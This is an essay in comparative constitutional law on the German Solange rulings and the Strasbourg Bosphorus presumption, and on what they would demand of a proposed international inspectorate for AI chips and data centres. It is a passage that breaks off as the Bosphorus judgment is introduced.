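# The Solange condition: equivalent protection of fundamental rights in international bodies, and what it would require of an AI inspectorate

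## Why courts attach conditions to international power, and what an AI inspectorate would do

The Solange condition is a rule of German constitutional law about international bodies that Germany allows to exercise public power inside the country. The Federal Constitutional Court refrains from reviewing what such a body does only as long as (in German, *solange*) the body protects fundamental rights to a standard essentially equivalent to that of the German constitution. The protection must match in substance and effect but need not be identical. The court set out the condition in two rulings, in 1974 and 1986, on what is now the European Union. The European Court of Human Rights has a related test, the Bosphorus presumption, from a 2005 judgment about an aircraft that Ireland had impounded.

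These tests matter to anyone who wants international inspection of artificial intelligence. An AI inspectorate (from here on, the Inspectorate) would be an international body that checks whether AI developers and data centres comply with a treaty. No such body exists. Cold War arms inspectors looked mostly at government property, but most AI chips belong to companies, which are likely to challenge inspections in court.

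Suppose inspectors visit a data centre near Frankfurt and count fewer chips than the operator declared. They conclude that the missing chips are running somewhere in secret and report a breach to the member states, which stop chip deliveries to the operator. The operator says it sent the chips back to the manufacturer for repair. If a German authority had made this mistake, the operator could challenge it in an administrative court. It cannot sue the Inspectorate there, because international organisations are normally immune from suit in national courts unless they consent. Suing Germany may not help either, if no German official decided anything. Unless the treaty provides a tribunal, the operator has no court to hear its case.

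Immunity stops the courts of any one member state from freezing an international organisation's money or demanding its files. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations shields the UN from every form of legal process that it has not agreed to, protects its premises and archives from search, and covers its officials for their official acts. An inspectorate needs this protection more than most bodies do, since a state under suspicion could otherwise have its own judges hold up the inspection. A drafter can therefore hardly leave immunity out of the charter, and has to decide what will replace the national judge. The 1946 Convention requires the UN to provide ways of settling disputes "of a private law character", such as quarrels over contracts, but a finding that a company broke an AI treaty is not a dispute of that kind.

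### How a treaty comes to bind a company

Most treaties bind only states. If a treaty requires data centres to declare their chips, a state normally passes a law to that effect, its own officials enforce it and its own courts hear the complaints. Everyone affected can therefore go to a judge, and immunity hardly matters.

In Germany an important treaty needs an act of approval, the statute by which parliament consents to the treaty and gives it effect in German law. Because the act is a German statute, the Constitutional Court can review it even when the court has no jurisdiction over the organisation the treaty creates. The court used this power in February 2020, when it declared void the act of approval for the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court because the Bundestag had not passed the act with the two-thirds majority the constitution required.

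Some treaties go further and let the international body act directly on people and firms, with no national decision in between. German law calls this a transfer of sovereign powers. Article 23 of the constitution governs transfers to the EU, and Article 24(1) governs transfers to other international organisations. The European Patent Office in Munich, for example, grants and revokes patents with effect in Germany. A company whose patent is revoked by the office appeals to the office's own boards of appeal, because German courts cannot overturn the decision. Whether an AI treaty would involve a transfer depends largely on who has the power to enter buildings and demand answers.

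### The three courts and their texts

Lawyers tend to call the three courts by the cities they sit in. The Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, applies the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949. Anyone who believes that German public authority has violated their basic rights can bring a constitutional complaint, usually after trying the ordinary courts.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states. At present only states can be defendants there, so a company with a grievance against an international organisation must bring its case against a member state, either for what that state did on the organisation's behalf or for joining the organisation without securing adequate protection.

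The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, applies the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009. The Charter covers EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The court has no jurisdiction over an inspectorate that is not an EU body, but it can annul an EU measure that carries out the inspectorate's decisions. It can also examine a treaty before the EU joins. In 2017 it blocked an agreement with Canada on airline passengers' records this way, because parts of the text were incompatible with the Charter.

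All three texts give companies, including data centre operators, many fundamental rights. Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends basic rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of each right allows, and in 2011 the Karlsruhe court extended this to companies from other EU states. An American developer's subsidiary with its seat in Germany counts as domestic. Its American parent has far fewer rights, mainly procedural ones such as the right to a hearing. The Convention's first protocol protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". The Strasbourg court held in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002) that a company's offices can count as its home. French investigators had entered the offices of road-building firms and seized documents without a judge's warrant, and the court found a violation. The EU Charter adds the freedom to conduct a business, the protection of intellectual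 property and the right to an effective remedy before a tribunal.

Other rights, such as human dignity, belong mainly or only to human beings. The Charter's right to data protection covers a company only where its name identifies a person. But an inspection also affects the engineers who answer questions and the customers whose records pass through the machines.

### The standard set of inspection powers

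Proposals for AI inspection differ in ambition, and few are written as legal texts. But seven powers recur often enough, in the proposals or in the arms control practice they borrow from, to serve as a standard set against which to test the courts' conditions.

1. Receive declarations. Operators and governments tell the Inspectorate what AI chips they hold, where, and for what purpose. Later checks need such a list to check against. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have states gather their chips into declared facilities so that inspectors can confirm the chips' presence and activity.

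2. Visit data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise visits to data centres, chip factories and chip stores as feasible now. Their drawback is labour: inspectors cannot be everywhere, or anywhere all the time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit visits to the largest clusters, and suggests that inspectors might open only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. Inspectors could also compare the building with its declared design, a practice that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear sites. The aim would be to rule out hidden rooms with undeclared chips in them.

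3. Read compute logs. A compute log records which chips ran, when, and on what sort of job. An operator can falsify a log, so the proposals combine records with equipment that inspectors trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies them. Checking what the chips compute is harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computations, but could do so after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special verification hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that all sides have checked and that can process the evidence without exposing secrets.

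4. Interview staff. The IAEA already interviews scientists and employees, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes. An engineer can explain what a log leaves out. He or she may also have reason to fear dismissal, or prosecution, for the answer.

5. Place auditors inside firms. The best precedent comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A resident auditor at an AI company would have no gate to watch. The job would be to follow training runs and safety tests from within, which means seeing a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty.

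6. Make challenge inspections. These are short-notice inspections of a site on suspicion, usually at another state's request, and they are the main tool against facilities that nobody declared.

7. Report breaches. The Inspectorate tells the member states, and possibly the public, that a company or a state has broken the rules.

These powers do not include fining a company or switching off its machines, which is left to the states. But the seventh power can still have serious consequences for a company like the operator near Frankfurt, because a report has most of the effect of a penalty once governments act on it by withholding chips or licences.

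A challenge inspection begins with one state accusing another, which states have been reluctant to do, especially when the suspect has a powerful patron. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore let anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically. This would avoid the diplomatic problem, but I would guess that a judge would see a legal problem with it.

A court deciding whether the suspicion justified the entry would expect an official's reasons and find a software threshold instead. The choice of inspector also matters. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, sorted 99 verification mechanisms from arms control agreements and found that institutional bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, though they account for only 21% of all the mechanisms. The sample is small, but the result fits the intuition that a suspected state would rather admit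 a neutral body than its accuser.

All seven powers are more contentious for AI than for the arms control they are modelled on, for two reasons. The first is commercial secrecy. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, and AI developers have at least as much to hide from competitors. The usual answer is managed access, which lets inspectors verify what they need to while shielding unrelated secrets. The second is the kind of judgment inspectors have to make. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a chemical weapons inspector asks whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. A company can dispute a finding of danger much more easily, and a tribunal will find it harder to review.

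### Proposals as of December 2026

No international body holds these powers over AI, and the governments that want one have so far agreed only to explore the idea. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for such a body. It was signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

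Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison overstates the text, which binds nobody and does not mention inspectors. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because any inspection of the leading developers would need those countries' consent.

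The scientists' letter of 13 October makes a narrower request. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that it calls for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. About 400 people from 34 countries had signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Six days later, InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499 signatories.

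Britain's plan is the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign at a summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, including that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, but does not say who would employ those experts. US President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

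Some AI companies are ahead of their governments on this. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could enable a coordinated slowdown of AI development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The Uppsala proposal, also from June 2026, comes closest to the standard set. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built inspectorate whose institutional model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its first layer would be a global monitoring network like the one that detects nuclear tests. Inspectors would visit sites to follow up anomalies and requests from states, and would also visit the largest facilities routinely.

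Neither the leaders' call nor the Uppsala proposal provides a place where an inspected company could complain. That omission is understandable in a one-page appeal and a short research note, but a treaty would soon have to correct it. Of the 20 countries whose leaders signed the call in September, 12 are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights and 8 belong to the EU, whose Commission president also signed. Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed for Germany, which would need to pass an act of approval to join a treaty that grew out of the call. Opponents could challenge that act in the Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe before any inspections began.

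## The German condition: Solange I, Solange II and the cases that followed

The judges in Karlsruhe would measure such an act of approval against conditions that originated in a dispute about maize. In the late 1960s a German trading firm obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal from the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. Community regulations required exporters to pay a deposit, which they lost if they did not export the full amount in time. The firm used only part of its licence, so a German grain agency kept DM 17,026.47.

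The firm sued in the Frankfurt Administrative Court, whose judges thought the deposit rule violated the Basic Law. They first referred the rule to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which upheld it in December 1970 and added that national law, even constitutional law, cannot override Community law. The Frankfurt judges were not satisfied, and in November 1971 they referred the same rule to the Constitutional Court. The German government objected that the procedure did not extend to Community regulations.

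### Solange I: review until the Community has a catalogue of rights

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974), now known as Solange I, the majority held that Article 24, on the transfer of sovereign powers, "cannot be taken literally". The article opens the German legal order to law from outside, but it does not allow an international body to alter the basic structure of the constitution, which includes the basic rights, without a formal amendment.

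The majority found that the Community lacked both a directly elected parliament with legislative powers and a written catalogue of rights as reliable as the German one. The European Court of Justice had been favourable to fundamental rights, but its case law alone could not provide the necessary certainty. Until the Community had a catalogue that a parliament had adopted and that matched the Basic Law's, German courts could refer Community rules to the Federal Constitutional Court. They had to do so if they had already asked the Court of Justice for a ruling and still thought that a rule violated a basic right. The majority expected this difficulty to disappear as the Community matured.

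The Federal Constitutional Court claimed only the power to forbid German authorities and courts to apply a Community regulation. It said that it never rules on whether such a regulation is valid. It could intervene in the maize case because the grain agency was a German authority, and the Basic Law binds German authorities whatever rules they are carrying out. At that time the court would not hear a complaint aimed directly at a Community regulation.

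That limit would have left a large gap in protection against an inspectorate whose own staff enter buildings. The court has since closed that gap. In its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, it undertook to protect basic rights in Germany against the Community's own acts as well, and in 2022 it applied a minimum standard to the appeal system of the European Patent Office.

The firm still lost, for reasons set out in the older translation, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Solange I-Beschluß* (1974). The judges regarded the forfeited deposit as similar to the security that parties to a private contract often lodge, not as a penalty, and a trader who applied for a licence knew the risk. The rule affected how exporters did business but not whether they could enter the trade, so it would violate occupational freedom only if the burden was excessive. The European Court of Justice had also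 read the exception for force majeure generously. Exporters could recover the deposit if something beyond their control had stopped them and they could have avoided the consequences only through disproportionate sacrifice. The German judges considered this much the same as the German principle of proportionality. They therefore held that the referral, though admissible, was unfounded.

All eight judges agreed on that result. They split five to three on whether to hear the case at all, and judges Rupp, Hirsch and Wand wrote a dissent. *Resistance to European Law and Constitutional Identity in Germany* counts it among the court's earliest dissents and notes that the judges did not split along political lines, since the three were a liberal, a social democrat and a conservative. The dissenters thought that Germany had agreed to a separate legal order with its own protection of rights, which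 the European Court of Justice was already providing, and that the Constitutional Court had no jurisdiction to test Community law against the Basic Law. If courts in every member state tested Community law against their own constitutions, a regulation could apply in some countries and not in others.

Later critics have mostly sided with the dissenters. Mayer (2025), in *A Parallel Legal Universe*, notes that the majority described a Community whose law-making institutions would all answer fully to a parliament. Taken literally, the EU does not meet that description even today. Mayer concludes that the majority either misunderstood how the Community made law or knowingly asked for the impossible. He adds that the majority never explained how its claim fitted with the Community treaty, in which the member states had promised not to take disputes about the treaty to any other forum. On this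 precedent, a clause giving an inspectorate's tribunal the exclusive right to interpret its treaty would not keep the German court out.

### Solange II: no review while protection holds

On 9 July 1976 a German company applied for a licence to import 1,000 tons of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan. The federal food agency refused, because the European Commission had been restricting mushroom imports since 1974 to protect the Community's market. The company replied that mushrooms were now scarce and the market needed no protection. The Commission lifted the restrictions at the start of 1977 and the company got its licence, but it continued the case because it feared more refusals. The European Court of Justice upheld the restrictions in 1982. The Federal Administrative Court followed that ruling, and the company brought a constitutional complaint.

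The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 22 October 1986* (1986), or Solange II, unanimously rejected the complaint and reversed the default set in 1974, when the court had claimed the right to review Community legislation until the Community's protection of fundamental rights improved. The court kept its jurisdiction but would not exercise it as long as the Community, and the Luxembourg court in particular, generally protected fundamental rights in a way essentially equivalent to what the Basic Law treats as inalienable. Referrals like the one from Frankfurt in 1971 became inadmissible.

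The Karlsruhe judges discussed at length how the Luxembourg court's case law had changed. In 1959 and 1960 the Luxembourg court had turned away coal traders who relied on the German constitution, and had found no general guarantee of vested rights in the law of the Coal and Steel Community. It first treated fundamental rights as part of the general principles of Community law in *Stauder* (1969). The Karlsruhe judges gave most weight to *Nold*, decided in May 1974, in which the Luxembourg court said that it could not uphold measures incompatible with rights that the member states' constitutions protect. Several judgments applied the rights to property and to practise a trade, including *Hauer* (1979), the case of a German wine grower who wanted to plant new vines.

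Other judgments supplied procedural protections: proportionality, a ban on retroactive penalties, a duty to give reasons, and a right to an effective remedy. In one of them, *National Panasonic* (1980), Commission officials had inspected a company's offices unannounced. The Federal Constitutional Court cited it for proportionality and the right to be heard.

The judges also relied on two political statements. In April 1977 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission jointly declared that they would respect fundamental rights as derived from the national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. A year later the heads of state and government declared that respect for representative democracy and human rights was an essential element of membership. Neither declaration was part of the treaties, but the judges gave both legal weight because they showed how all the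 member states understood the treaties.

The Community still had no binding catalogue of rights of the kind the court had demanded in 1974. But every member state had joined the Convention with its parliament's approval, and the European Parliament had adopted the 1977 declaration, and the judges decided that together these were close enough. In a forgiving reading of its earlier order, the court explained that it had mentioned the lack of an elected legislature as part of a description of the Community in 1974, and that the constitution did not require the Community to remedy this before the court suspended its own review. The court also relaxed its standard from "congruent" to "essentially equivalent" protection, and accepted that the protection the European Court of Justice had built up case by case might still have gaps.

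An AI inspectorate would have trouble relying on the same kind of evidence. The Community had seventeen years of judgments since *Stauder*, while a new body would have none when the Bundestag voted. Its charter would therefore have to set out much of what Luxembourg had developed in practice. The judges did not object that the Community had not joined the Convention, because Community law referred to the Convention and Strasbourg's case law gave those references content. A charter that bound the Inspectorate to the Convention rights could draw on that case law in a similar way.

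### What an international body has to offer

Four sentences in the Solange II order apply to any international organisation that receives sovereign powers under Article 24(1). They are the closest thing to a specification in the Solange rulings.

The opening sentence sets the threshold the Federal Constitutional Court applies: whether the body's powers could encroach on the essence of basic rights inside Germany, and whether the judicial protection that the Basic Law requires would cease to apply. Inspections by German officials would leave that protection in place. An inspectorate that could itself enter the data centre near Frankfurt, and that was outside the jurisdiction of German courts, would probably cross the threshold. It would then have to offer protection essentially equivalent to what the Basic Law treats as inalienable. That standard is much narrower than the full German case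 law on basic rights.

The court then says that this "generally requires" individuals to have access to independent courts, a wording that leaves a little room for exceptions. When it examined the Luxembourg court, it looked at whether the rules required that court's members to be independent and impartial, whether their status made them personally secure, and whether they decided according to law. An ombudsman inside the Inspectorate would not meet that description, nor would a committee of diplomats from the member states, because diplomats take instructions from their governments.

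These courts must have enough jurisdiction, including the power to decide questions of both fact and law. The Frankfurt operator's dispute is almost entirely about facts. To find out where the missing chips went, a tribunal would need the power to examine the shipping records and, if necessary, order a recount, not only to check whether the inspectors had followed their manual.

The depth of review has to suit the protection the complainant seeks, which leaves room for some deference. In Solange II, the European Court of Justice had asked whether the Commission had used its margin of assessment correctly, and the German Federal Constitutional Court did not object. A tribunal could probably give inspectors similar latitude when they judge whether an AI capability is dangerous, but deference on a chip count would be much harder to justify.

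The court also sets requirements for procedure. A party has a right to be heard, so the operator would have to learn what the inspectors had found and be able to answer before the tribunal decided. It must also have appropriate means of challenge and defence, which for a technical finding would presumably include its own expert evidence and a chance to contest the inspectors' measurements. The court adds the right to choose competent lawyers freely, which could be difficult to grant in full because inspectors may be handling state secrets. If a treaty admitted only lawyers from a short list with security clearance, its supporters would have to explain why that restriction was tolerable.

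Finally, the tribunal must be able to impose adequate and effective sanctions when someone violates a fundamental right. An advisory opinion would not be enough. If the operator was right about the chips, the tribunal would at least have to set aside the finding of a breach. It might also have to award compensation, since the operator may have gone months without deliveries.

The Federal Constitutional Court does not require an appeal to a German court. The mushroom company had argued that the Basic Law entitled it to a remedy in Germany against the European Court of Justice's ruling. The German court answered that the Basic Law guarantees neither a further level of appeal nor backup jurisdiction for German courts over international ones. A treaty with a single tribunal and no appeal can therefore meet the Solange condition.

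### Why one wrong decision is not enough

The mushroom company also claimed that the Luxembourg judges had denied it a proper hearing. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to investigate. It reasoned that even if the claim was true, one violation would not show that the Luxembourg court generally denied people a hearing, and only a general denial could cast doubt on the act of approval.

This is because the German court is reviewing parliament's act of approval. The Basic Law binds parliament, so the court asks whether parliament was allowed to hand over these powers on these terms. The decision to do so is unconstitutional if the international body has a structural deficit, meaning a general failure of protection built into its rules or settled practice. A bad judgment by an international tribunal is not enough, just as a bad judgment by a court in Celle does not discredit the German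 courts.

Another, practical reason is that if each member state's courts corrected the errors they noticed, a common rule would soon mean different things in different countries. This could make an inspection treaty fail. States would accept inspectors largely because their rivals had to accept them too, and they would not trust a system in which national judges could excuse their own countries' companies one at a time.

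Under the Solange condition, the individual bears the consequences of a tribunal's mistake in a single case. Suppose the Inspectorate's tribunal hears the Frankfurt operator fairly and examines the shipping records, but gets the answer wrong. The operator could expect no help from the Federal Constitutional Court. Its position would be much better if the tribunal's statute barred all companies from seeing the evidence against them. That defect would be apparent from the treaty's text and would affect every case, so opponents could raise it before the first inspection. For a drafter, faults in the text are more dangerous than the mistakes inspectors will inevitably make.

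### Bananas, an arrest warrant and a search engine

In the 1990s some German lawyers thought the court was about to take back its jurisdiction, because its Maastricht judgment had described it as protecting basic rights in cooperation with the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Frankfurt Administrative Court, where both the maize and the mushroom cases had begun, had a suitable dispute before it and read the judgment as an invitation to refer it.

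Until 1993 Germany could import a set quantity of bananas free of duty, 1.371 million tonnes in 1992. A Community regulation ended this, supporting growers in the Community and in certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and putting a quota of 2 million tonnes a year on most other imports. Importers originally paid a duty of 100 ECU (the Community's unit of account) per tonne within the quota and 850 ECU beyond it. Nineteen companies of the Atlanta group, which had imported an average of 410,000 tonnes a year of the bananas now under quota, complained that the regulation violated their rights to property, occupational freedom and equal treatment. The European Court of Justice upheld the regulation in 1995, and a year later the Frankfurt administrative court referred the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court.

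The Frankfurt judges waited more than three years to learn that their referral was inadmissible. In its *Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000* (2000), the Federal Constitutional Court held that anyone attacking Community legislation must show in detail that European protection has generally declined below the standard required since Solange II. The referral or complaint has to compare national and European protection as the court had done in 1986. The Frankfurt judges had only explained what was wrong with the banana rules. The European Court of Justice had meanwhile told the Commission to take transitional measures for importers in difficulty, which did not suggest a general decline. The Federal Constitutional Court also repeated that it did not expect identical protection in each area. By then the test for the EU was also in the constitution, because in 1992 parliament had added Article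 23, which requires an essentially comparable level of protection.

A banana importer would therefore have to submit a lengthy account of European fundamental rights before any judge considered its quota. This has made the Solange condition very difficult to invoke against the EU. A new inspectorate could not count on the same protection, at least at first, because the banana order protects a body that the court had already examined and approved. A complainant could not show that an inspectorate had declined from a standard it had never met, so the first complaint would probably require the court to make that initial assessment.

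In December 2015 the court opened a second route, for which a single case is enough. In 1992 a court in Florence had sentenced an American citizen in his absence to thirty years in prison for cocaine offences and membership of a criminal organisation. German authorities arrested him in 2014 on a European arrest warrant, which obliges EU states, with few exceptions, to hand over wanted people to each other. He said he had known nothing of the trial and that an Italian appeal court would not normally hear new evidence. The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court allowed the extradition, remarking that a hearing of new evidence was at any rate "not impossible".

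The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) reversed that decision. The judges reasoned that punishment presupposes individual guilt, that this principle follows from human dignity, and that human dignity belongs to the part of the constitution that neither parliament nor European integration can touch. The court protects that part in every individual case through what it calls identity review. A complainant must still explain in detail how their dignity is at stake, but does not have to prove a general decline in rights protection. The court found that the Düsseldorf judges should have examined Italian law and practice more thoroughly before sending someone to prison there for thirty years.

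Sarmiento (2016), in *Awakenings*, noted that the Federal Constitutional Court had never before applied identity review to a case that EU law fully covered. According to Völkerrechtsblog, some commentators spoke of a "Solange III", and one compared the ruling to setting off a bomb. The outcome was milder, because the court found that EU law, properly read, already required a real re-examination of the evidence and so did not need to be set aside.

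Identity review would seldom help a data centre operator, since companies have no human dignity to protect, but it could help an engineer. If a German court convicted an engineer, or extradited them for punishment abroad, based on an inspector's report that no judge had properly tested, the engineer could make the argument from individual guilt however good the Inspectorate's tribunal was in general.

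The ruling of November 2019 arose from a television feature about "the dirty tricks of employers", for which a German broadcaster interviewed the managing director of a company in 2010. The broadcaster later put the transcript online, and a Google search for her name returned it among the top results. Google refused to remove the link, and the Celle Higher Regional Court ruled in Google's favour. She then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected her complaint.

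The Federal Constitutional Court's *Right to be forgotten II* (2019) is important because the court reviewed the Celle judgment against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Basic Law's rights did not apply because EU law regulates data protection fully and uniformly. Until then, the court had left such cases to the ordinary courts and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. It explained that individuals cannot themselves complain to the Court of Justice that a national court has misapplied the Charter, and that the Constitutional Court's own role would shrink as EU law expanded if it did not review such cases. Questions about what the Charter means still go to the Court of Justice unless the answer is already clear.

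If the EU joined an AI treaty and carried it out through uniform EU rules, a German operator could therefore ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review how German courts had applied those rules. The court left open whether it would also review the validity of EU legislation against the Charter.

Under the 2019 order, the Basic Law's rights remain in force beneath EU law as a "dormant framework", and the Solange condition survives as a backup. But the Federal Constitutional Court now assesses equivalence for the particular fundamental right in question. The assessment is still a general one, and the judges assumed that the EU passes it, chiefly because the Charter is binding. A body with more uneven protection might fail. If an inspectorate's charter protected trade secrets thoroughly but did not cover the privacy of staff, the protection of trade secrets could not make up for the omission.

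### Does the condition have any force?

The court did not find in any of these rulings that the Community or the EU had failed the Solange condition. In 1974 it asserted a right of review and then upheld the deposit. In 1986 it suspended that right, and in 2000 it made the suspension hard to end. Even the extradition order of 2015 left EU law untouched. One could fairly conclude that the condition has no practical force, and that the drafters of an AI treaty can satisfy it with a few sentences about the rule of law.

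In May 2020 the court declared that a Luxembourg judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases exceeded the powers that the member states had given the EU. The ruling shows that the court sometimes defies Luxembourg, but it concerned the limits of EU powers, which the court reviews separately, and it does not show that the judges would act as boldly over fundamental rights.

The usual reply is that the condition worked as a threat. The European Court of Justice wanted Community law to apply in the same way in every member state, and a German refusal would have prevented that, so its judges developed a case law on fundamental rights that left the German Constitutional Court with nothing to object to. Lang, Kovács and Kumm rank Solange I among the German court's most influential decisions, which suggests that people took the threat seriously.

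Some historians doubt this account, and the dates support them. Luxembourg recognised fundamental rights in *Stauder* in 1969. It decided *Nold*, the judgment that most impressed the Karlsruhe judges, on 14 May 1974, fifteen days before Solange I, so Solange I cannot have caused it. *Nold*, which drew on human rights treaties as well as national constitutions, also has another explanation. France had ratified the European Convention on Human Rights on 3 May, so all the member states were now parties to it.

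But the pressure had started well before 1974. In October 1967 the Karlsruhe court had expressly left open whether it could review Community law against the Basic Law's rights. Mayer reports evidence that Luxembourg's 1970 judgment in the maize case was partly a response to a lecture by a German law professor, Hans Heinrich Rupp (not the dissenting judge), who had rejected the primacy of Community law that January in Trier, near Luxembourg. In 1973 the Italian Constitutional Court reserved the right to intervene in an extreme case. When Luxembourg decided *Nold*, the maize case had been pending in Karlsruhe for two and a half years, so the Luxembourg judges could already foresee that a ruling like Solange I might come.

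The link is easier to trace for the political declarations. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1976)37* (1976) discussed Solange I, observing that the German judges had found no actual conflict with basic rights but had based their claim to review on the lack of a written catalogue enacted by an elected parliament. The European Parliament joined in making the joint declaration that followed in 1977, and in 1986 the German judges accepted that declaration as a sufficient substitute for such a catalogue. This is what one would expect if the Commission and the others had acted because of Solange I, though it does not prove that they did.

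Most plausibly, German and Italian judges together pushed the Court of Justice to do more to protect fundamental rights, which it had some reasons to do anyway. It is impossible to say how far it would have gone without them. The three judges who dissented from Solange I in 1974 thought that it was already doing enough.

The German pressure worked partly because the judges in Luxembourg could respond to objections in their next case, without asking any government to amend a treaty. An inspectorate without a tribunal would have nobody who could do this. Its member states would have to renegotiate the charter, and the inspected powers would be part of the negotiations.

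The threat would be more credible against a new treaty than it was against the Community. By 1974 Germany had belonged to the Community for sixteen years, and refusing to apply its law would have caused a crisis. Blocking an act of approval before Germany has joined is far less disruptive, and the German court did this with the Unified Patent Court agreement, although only over a defect in the vote. Germany's negotiators could use this before signature by telling the other governments that the court might block a treaty without a tribunal.

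## The European Court of Human Rights: the Bosphorus presumption

A company whose case the German Federal Constitutional Court rejects because its complaint concerns only one wrong decision can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but only against a state, not the organisation itself. Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires every state party to secure the Convention rights to everyone within its jurisdiction, with no exception for actions that another treaty requires.

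If an organisation orders Germany to do something that violates a Convention right, Germany has to breach either its obligations to the organisation or the Convention. If the court excused whatever states did on an organisation's orders, governments could escape the Convention by founding an organisation to do what they may not do themselves.

The European Commission of Human Rights gave an early answer in February 1990. It screened applications for the court until the late 1990s and was separate from the EU's Commission in Brussels. In *M. & Co. v. Germany*, the EU body had fined a German company for breaking competition law, and the German authorities were enforcing the fine. The company argued that Germany should first have checked whether the proceedings had been fair. The human rights commission replied that states may transfer powers to an organisation provided that fundamental rights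 receive equivalent protection there. It was satisfied that the Community provided this, and dismissed the complaint without examining how the company had been treated. This approach was very close to that of Solange II, decided just over three years earlier.

In *Matthews v. United Kingdom* (1999), by contrast, the Strasbourg court found that Britain had violated the right to free elections. A resident of Gibraltar could not register to vote in the 1994 European Parliament elections because the member states had agreed that Britain would hold them only in the United Kingdom. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg could not strike down that agreement, which had the rank of a treaty. Britain had entered into the treaties freely, so the Strasbourg court held it responsible for their consequences.

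*Matthews* is a greater concern for the drafter of an AI treaty than most of the later cases, because an inspectorate's charter would also be a treaty that states entered into freely. If its text denied companies a hearing, the member states could hardly argue that someone else had made the rule.

### The aircraft in Dublin

In April 1992 Bosphorus Airways, a new Turkish charter company, leased two Boeing 737s, its only aircraft, from Yugoslav Airlines for four years. It paid $1 million for each on delivery and $150,000 a month after that. A year later the UN Security Council, which was trying to stop the war in Bosnia, told all states to impound any aircraft in which a person or company in or operating from Serbia and Montenegro held a majority or controlling interest. The European Community copied the rule into a regulation, which took effect on 28 April 1993.

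One of the planes landed in Dublin for maintenance on 17 May. Irish officials asked the UN whether the work was allowed and were first told, informally, that there was no problem. On 28 May the company paid the $250,000 bill. The authorities stopped the plane as it waited for clearance to take off. In June the UN's sanctions committee told Ireland that it should already have impounded the plane.

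Nobody seriously suggested that the lease was a way to evade the sanctions. In June 1994 the Irish High Court ruled that the regulation did not cover a plane that Yugoslav Airlines owned but did not operate. The transport minister then detained the plane on another ground, and in January 1996 the High Court quashed that decision too, partly because the minister had been so slow while an innocent company lost money every day. The sanctions had been relaxed in October 1994 to let Yugoslav Airlines fly its own planes again, but the change did not cover aircraft that a state had already impounded.

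The Irish Supreme Court had asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what the regulation meant. The Court answered in July 1996 that ownership was decisive, and that the aim of ending the war justified even substantial harm to businesses that had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court considered itself bound by this answer and ruled for the minister. By then Bosphorus Airways' four-year lease had run out, and the company had lost about three years of it. Ireland returned the plane to Yugoslav Airlines in 1997.

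### How the judges reached their answer

The company complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Ireland had violated its right to property. In *Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland* (2005), seventeen judges held unanimously that Ireland had not.

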